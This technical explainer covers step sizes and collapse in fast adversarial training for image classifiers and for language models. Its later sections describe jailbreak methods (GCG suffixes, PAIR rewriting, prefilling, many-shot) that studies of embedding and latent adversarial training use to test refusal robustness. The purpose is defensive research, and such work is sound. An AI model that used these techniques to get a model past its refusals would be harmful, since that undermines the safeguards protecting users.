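The ℓ2 version of PGD divides the gradient g by its length, so that the step size α is the length of the whole step:

δₖ₊₁ = project( δₖ + α · g / ‖g‖₂ )

If a step makes the change to the image longer than ε, the projection scales it back to length ε. Gowal and colleagues used ten steps of 15/255 at an ℓ2 budget of 128/255 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image, this budget would change each value by 2.3/255, but the attack can concentrate it on fewer values. Their best networks had 74.50% robust accuracy without extra data and 80.53% with it. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the figures were 57.20% and 65.88%.

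The reach rule for ℓ∞ attacks doesn't apply here. In 3,072 dimensions, a uniformly random point in the ℓ2 ball is almost always very close to the surface, in a direction nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The attack therefore has to turn the change towards the gradient. If the gradient stays constant, let r be the part of the change that lies along it divided by the part perpendicular to it. Each step then replaces r with

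r + (α/ε) · √(1 + r²)

The attack starts at r = 0 and achieves r / √(1 + r²) of the possible rise in loss.

| ℓ2 attack from a random start | Total travel | Share of the possible rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step of 1.5ε | 1.5ε | 83% |
| 7 steps of 2.5ε/7 | 2.5ε | 98% |
| 10 steps of 15/255, budget 128/255 | 1.17ε | 81% |
| 10 steps of ε/5 | 2ε | 95% |

All four attacks would achieve the full rise if they started at the unaltered image. Steps of 15/255 are therefore a little short for an attack that starts near the surface of the ball. A better first choice is 2ε/K, or about 26/255.

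*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (Goodwin, Brown and Helus, 2020) compares the one-step and seven-step attacks in the table. It trains ResNet-50 networks for 150 epochs, with a budget of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on Restricted ImageNet, which merges some ImageNet classes into a few broad groups.

| Training | Hours on CIFAR-10 | Hours on Restricted ImageNet |
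|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.2 | 17.7 |
| One step | 2.9 | 39.8 |
| Seven steps | 9.1 | 127.5 |

In tests at a range of budgets, using 20 steps and ten restarts, one-step training gave higher accuracy at small budgets and seven-step training gave higher accuracy at large ones. One would expect this if the weaker one-step attack acts like a smaller training budget.

Goodwin and colleagues tested the best checkpoint of each run, so their results wouldn't show a later collapse. On CIFAR-10, the best one-step checkpoint came about halfway through training. But other evidence also suggests that one-step training is more stable under ℓ2. In *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Mehouachi and Jabari observe that at small budgets catastrophic overfitting happens mainly under ℓ∞. Their remedy adjusts the norm during training according to how concentrated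 the gradient is. In the long ℓ2 runs by Rice and colleagues, the best one-step checkpoint was within a point of the best ten-step one. One step is therefore reasonable for a small ℓ2 budget, with the same PGD checks as for ℓ∞.

### Why an ℓ1 step changes few pixels

With an ℓ1 budget of 12, the attack has to change many pixel values to use the whole budget, because each value can move by at most 1. Under a linear loss, the best step moves the value with the largest gradient to the end of its range, then the value with the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each can move by 0.5 on average, so a budget of 12 is enough for about 24 values. Croce and Hein calculate the exact average as 24.7, which is less than 1% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image.

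An attack that changes so few values at a time makes slow progress. SLIDE, an older ℓ1 attack, instead changes a fixed share of the values at each step, normally the 1% with the largest gradients, and moves them all by equal amounts.

When Croce and Hein trained a network against ten-step SLIDE, its accuracy under a stronger 100-step attack fell close to zero around iteration 4,000, while it still resisted the ten-step attack. The steps were probably long enough, since ten steps of size 3.06, the size they used for SLIDE in their tests, cover about 2.5 times the budget.

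They suspect that SLIDE changes a similar number of pixels in every image, so the network never trains on the other changes the budget allows. Making SLIDE move 5% of the values prevented the collapse, but robust accuracy was only about 50% because this version is a weaker attack.

Their own attack, ℓ1-APGD, adapts the number of values it moves:

1. In training, the first step moves 5% of the values and has an ℓ1 length of ε.
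2. Each later step moves two thirds as many values as the best change found so far has altered.
3. If that number is no longer falling, the attack divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. If it is still falling, the attack goes back to the full step size and restarts from the best point.

In a ten-step run, the attack makes these adjustments at every step. It also uses an exact projection. Older attacks project onto the ℓ1 ball and then clip to the valid pixel range, which can leave part of the budget unused.

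A ResNet-18 trained with ten steps of this attack didn't collapse. It had 87.1% accuracy on unaltered images and 60.3% under an ℓ1 version of AutoAttack, compared with 51.9% for the next best network. Earlier researchers had reported less than 8% after training with ordinary ℓ1 PGD. The new attack changes the projection, the step size and the number of values moved, so the comparison doesn't show which change prevents the collapse. Croce and Hein say they have no final explanation.

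### One-step training under ℓ1

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, also blame attacks that move only the values with the largest gradients. Their one-step method, Fast-EG-ℓ1, moves every value in proportion to its gradient:

δ ← project( δ + √ε · g / ‖g‖₂ ), onto an ℓ1 ball of size 2ε

The projection reduces every change by the same amount and sets the smallest ones to zero, so the number of values that remain changed depends on the image. The step length √ε is the greatest straight-line length that any change within the ℓ1 budget ε can have, since no value can move by more than 1. At a budget of 12, it is about 3.5.

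The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results at this budget.

| Training method | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 36.29% | 0.76 |
| GradAlign | 36.38% | 1.52 |
| N-FGSM | 44.21% | 0.65 |
| NuAT | 48.35% | 1.01 |
| Fast-EG-ℓ1 | 50.27% | 0.67 |
| Multi-step Auto-PGD | 55.77% | 2.58 |

GradAlign, which reliably prevents collapse under ℓ∞, doubled the training time here and gained almost nothing. A remedy that works for one norm therefore needs retesting before it is used for another. Fast-EG-ℓ1 was the best one-step method but still trailed multi-step training by 5.5 points.

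Much of its benefit comes from training at twice the test budget.

| Training budget | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy at ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 69.70% | 38.15% |
| 1.5ε | 78.35% | 48.85% |
| 2ε | 76.14% | 50.27% |
| 2.5ε | 72.77% | 49.63% |
| 3ε | 70.05% | 48.10% |

Raising the training budget from ε to 2ε increased robust accuracy by 12 points and accuracy on unaltered images by 6. A larger budget usually increases robust accuracy but lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so training at ε may have partly failed. Anyone who copies the step formula but keeps a budget of ε would lose most of the gain.

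### ℓ0 attacks have to choose the right pixels

An ℓ0 attack can change a limited number of pixels by any amount, so it has to choose both which pixels to change and how to change them. The attack in *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models* separates these choices by writing the change as δ = p ⊙ m, where p holds the sizes of the changes, m is a mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. Gradients can't directly update m, so the attack updates a continuous version and converts it to an allowed mask. With the converted mask, p has a gradient only at the selected pixels, which can slow the search. The attack can avoid this by ignoring the conversion when it computes gradients.

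Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, got 0.0% robust accuracy from one-step training and 36.2% from 20-step training. They trace the one-step collapse to the attack's choice of pixels. A random start, which often helps under ℓ∞, didn't prevent it. Without early stopping, even 20-step training collapsed.

They also find that the loss surface is more jagged under ℓ0 than under the other three norms, which makes a single gradient a poor guide. Their method, Fast-LS-ℓ0, smooths the loss and reached 63.0%. A later version, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations* (2025), adds that training with several budgets can make the choice of pixels less of a problem.

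For both ℓ1 and ℓ0, ten or twenty steps are therefore not enough to rule out a collapse. The check during training should use a different attack from the one in the training loop, because a longer run of the same attack might miss the same changes.

### Attacks on a language model's embeddings

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can't change a token by a small amount, so text attacks have to search through combinations of tokens. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a common method, searches for a string of tokens that, when added to the prompt, makes the model answer a harmful request. One attack can need hundreds of thousands of model evaluations, so using GCG in training takes a great deal of computation.

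PGD becomes possible after a language model's first layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) changed the embeddings of a harmful prompt to make a particular harmful reply more likely. They then trained the model to refuse the altered prompt. To keep the model useful, one of their two methods also trains on ordinary conversations, and the other compares the model with its original version.

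Pixel values have the same range in every image, but the typical size of an embedding differs between models. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set each token's ℓ2 budget relative to the average size of the model's token embeddings.

| Model | Steps | Relative budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma (2 billion parameters) | 10 | 0.1 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) | 10 | 0.1 |
| Zephyr (7 billion) | 10 | 0.075 |
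| Mistral and Llama 2 (7 billion) | 10 | 0.05 |

A relative budget of 0.05 lets the attack move each embedding by up to 5% of the average embedding size. Xhonneux and colleagues used most of their compute to test whether the method works, and say a wider search might find a better balance between robustness and usefulness. Their ten attack steps are therefore a reasonable starting point, but have not been shown to be optimal.

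The step size needs care because the published update uses the sign of the gradient, while the budget ε limits the perturbation's ℓ2 length. A sign step moves every number in the embedding by α, so with d numbers its length is α√d. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, d is 4,096 and the length is 64α. Setting α to ε/4, as for images, would make each step 16 times as long as the budget. The total length of K steps, for comparison with the budget, is Kα√d.

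The sign step is also less efficient here. If the gradient's entries are normally distributed, a sign step raises a linear loss only about 80% as much as a step of the same length along the gradient.

### Attacks on hidden activations

The attack can also perturb a model's internal activations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied ℓ2 PGD to the residual stream, the set of numbers for each token that successive layers read and add to. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, they attacked layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, with a separate budget for each. They perturbed only the prompt's token positions, because the attack and the training use different replies.

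Attacking several layers usually worked better than attacking one, and they settled on four evenly spaced layers after trying others. They chose the budget with a sweep in every experiment. A relative budget that suits the embeddings can't simply be reused for the residual stream, because activations can differ in size from layer to layer.

The full method combined embedding and latent attacks and took nine times as many forward and backward passes as ordinary refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. By the K + 1 rule, this is consistent with eight attack steps if every training pass used an attack, or 16 if half of the training was on ordinary conversations. Adding the latent attack to the embedding attack didn't raise the multiple above nine. This is plausible because one backward pass can supply the gradients for all the attacked layers.

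### Whether the robustness carries over to text

Robustness to these attacks is useful mainly if it also protects against attacks made of real text. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three seeds for the trained models. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the prompt, and prefilling begins the model's answer with the start of a harmful reply.

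| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement in three of the four rows, but the continuous attacks cut the remaining success rates by at least half. They also lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.9% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that in some cases most of the replies their automatic grader counted as harmful might have been harmless, so the success rates may be too high. However, they could still get harmful answers with prompts they wrote by hand.

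Models trained with an untargeted attack, which only pushes the model away from the desired reply, resisted some text attacks about as well as models trained with a targeted one, but did much worse against others.

Xhonneux and colleagues also found that training on embedding attacks made models more robust to the text attacks GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN. In the best cases no attack succeeded, but the tests used only 40 harmful requests, so the true success rate could still be about 7%.

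These methods use much less compute than training on text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues needed 299 times fewer passes than R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues needed over 700 times fewer passes but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours, and GPU hours are a better measure of the compute used.

These multi-step recipes don't show whether one-step training would collapse on a language model. The evidence from images is mixed. One-step training seems more stable under an ℓ2 budget, but a sign step changes every number in an embedding by the same amount, as FGSM does with pixels. Anyone who tries one-step training should check for collapse by regularly attacking a fixed set of prompts with 10 and 100 steps in embedding space, as well as with text attacks.

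### A persistent attack on a model's weights

Continuing the same attack from batch to batch also saves steps. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) did this to study how a small language model works. The paper split the model's weight matrices into 38,912 simple parts and trained a second network to predict which parts each input needs. If the split is right, switching off any combination of the unneeded parts should leave the model's output almost unchanged. The attack searches for a combination that changes the output the most. It can switch each part off fully or partially, within limits set by how important the part is.

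Training used three attack updates per batch, with a step size of 0.01 and the Adam optimiser. Two updates came before the weight update, and the third shared the weight update's backward pass, as in "free" training. This takes three passes per batch, instead of the four that an ordinary three-step attack would need by the K + 1 rule.

Adam's steps are usually about as long as its step size, so three updates move a setting by only about 0.03, and crossing the full range from 0 to 1 would take roughly 33 batches. The attack can move this slowly because it never resets, and it makes 1.2 million updates over 400,000 batches. Carrying over a change from one batch to the next also makes more sense here than it does for images, because the attack still acts on the same parts of the model when the text changes.

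Bushnaq and colleagues warn that a persistent attack could get stuck at a poor local maximum during training, where it would no longer test the model. Their evaluation attack therefore starts over on every batch and takes more steps. As a rule of thumb, they keep the number of steps times the step size at about 2, so a longer attack takes smaller steps. The evaluation attack also uses the same settings for every text in a batch, so it has to find general faults and can't exploit the noise in a single text.

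The next table shows how far the output moved from the original model's output, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

| Evaluation steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

The split holds up fairly well under 20 steps but fails completely by 160. Under the usual definition, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8. A 20-step test would have missed this failure, much as ten-step tests missed failures in some of Xie and Yuille's ImageNet networks.

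For image classifiers, any failure under a longer attack within the budget is a real weakness. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't the right goal when testing a split of a language model into parts, because even unneeded parts add a little noise to the output. A strong enough attack can keep the parts whose noise pushes in one direction and switch off those that would cancel it, which changes the output even if the split is correct. Choosing the number of evaluation steps therefore partly means deciding which failures should count.
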